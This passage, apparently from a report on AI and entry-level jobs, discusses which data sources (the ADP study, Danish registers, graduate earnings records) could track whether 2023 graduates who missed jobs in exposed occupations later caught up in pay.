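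For the last row, researchers would have to follow individuals from one employer to the next. The ADP study can't follow someone who moves to a firm outside its sample. The Danish registers and Orr and colleagues' records of graduates' jobs and earnings are better suited to this. A study of people who left college in 2023 could show by the early 2030s whether those who missed a first job in an exposed occupation caught up in pay, and whether they did so in work that existed when they graduated.
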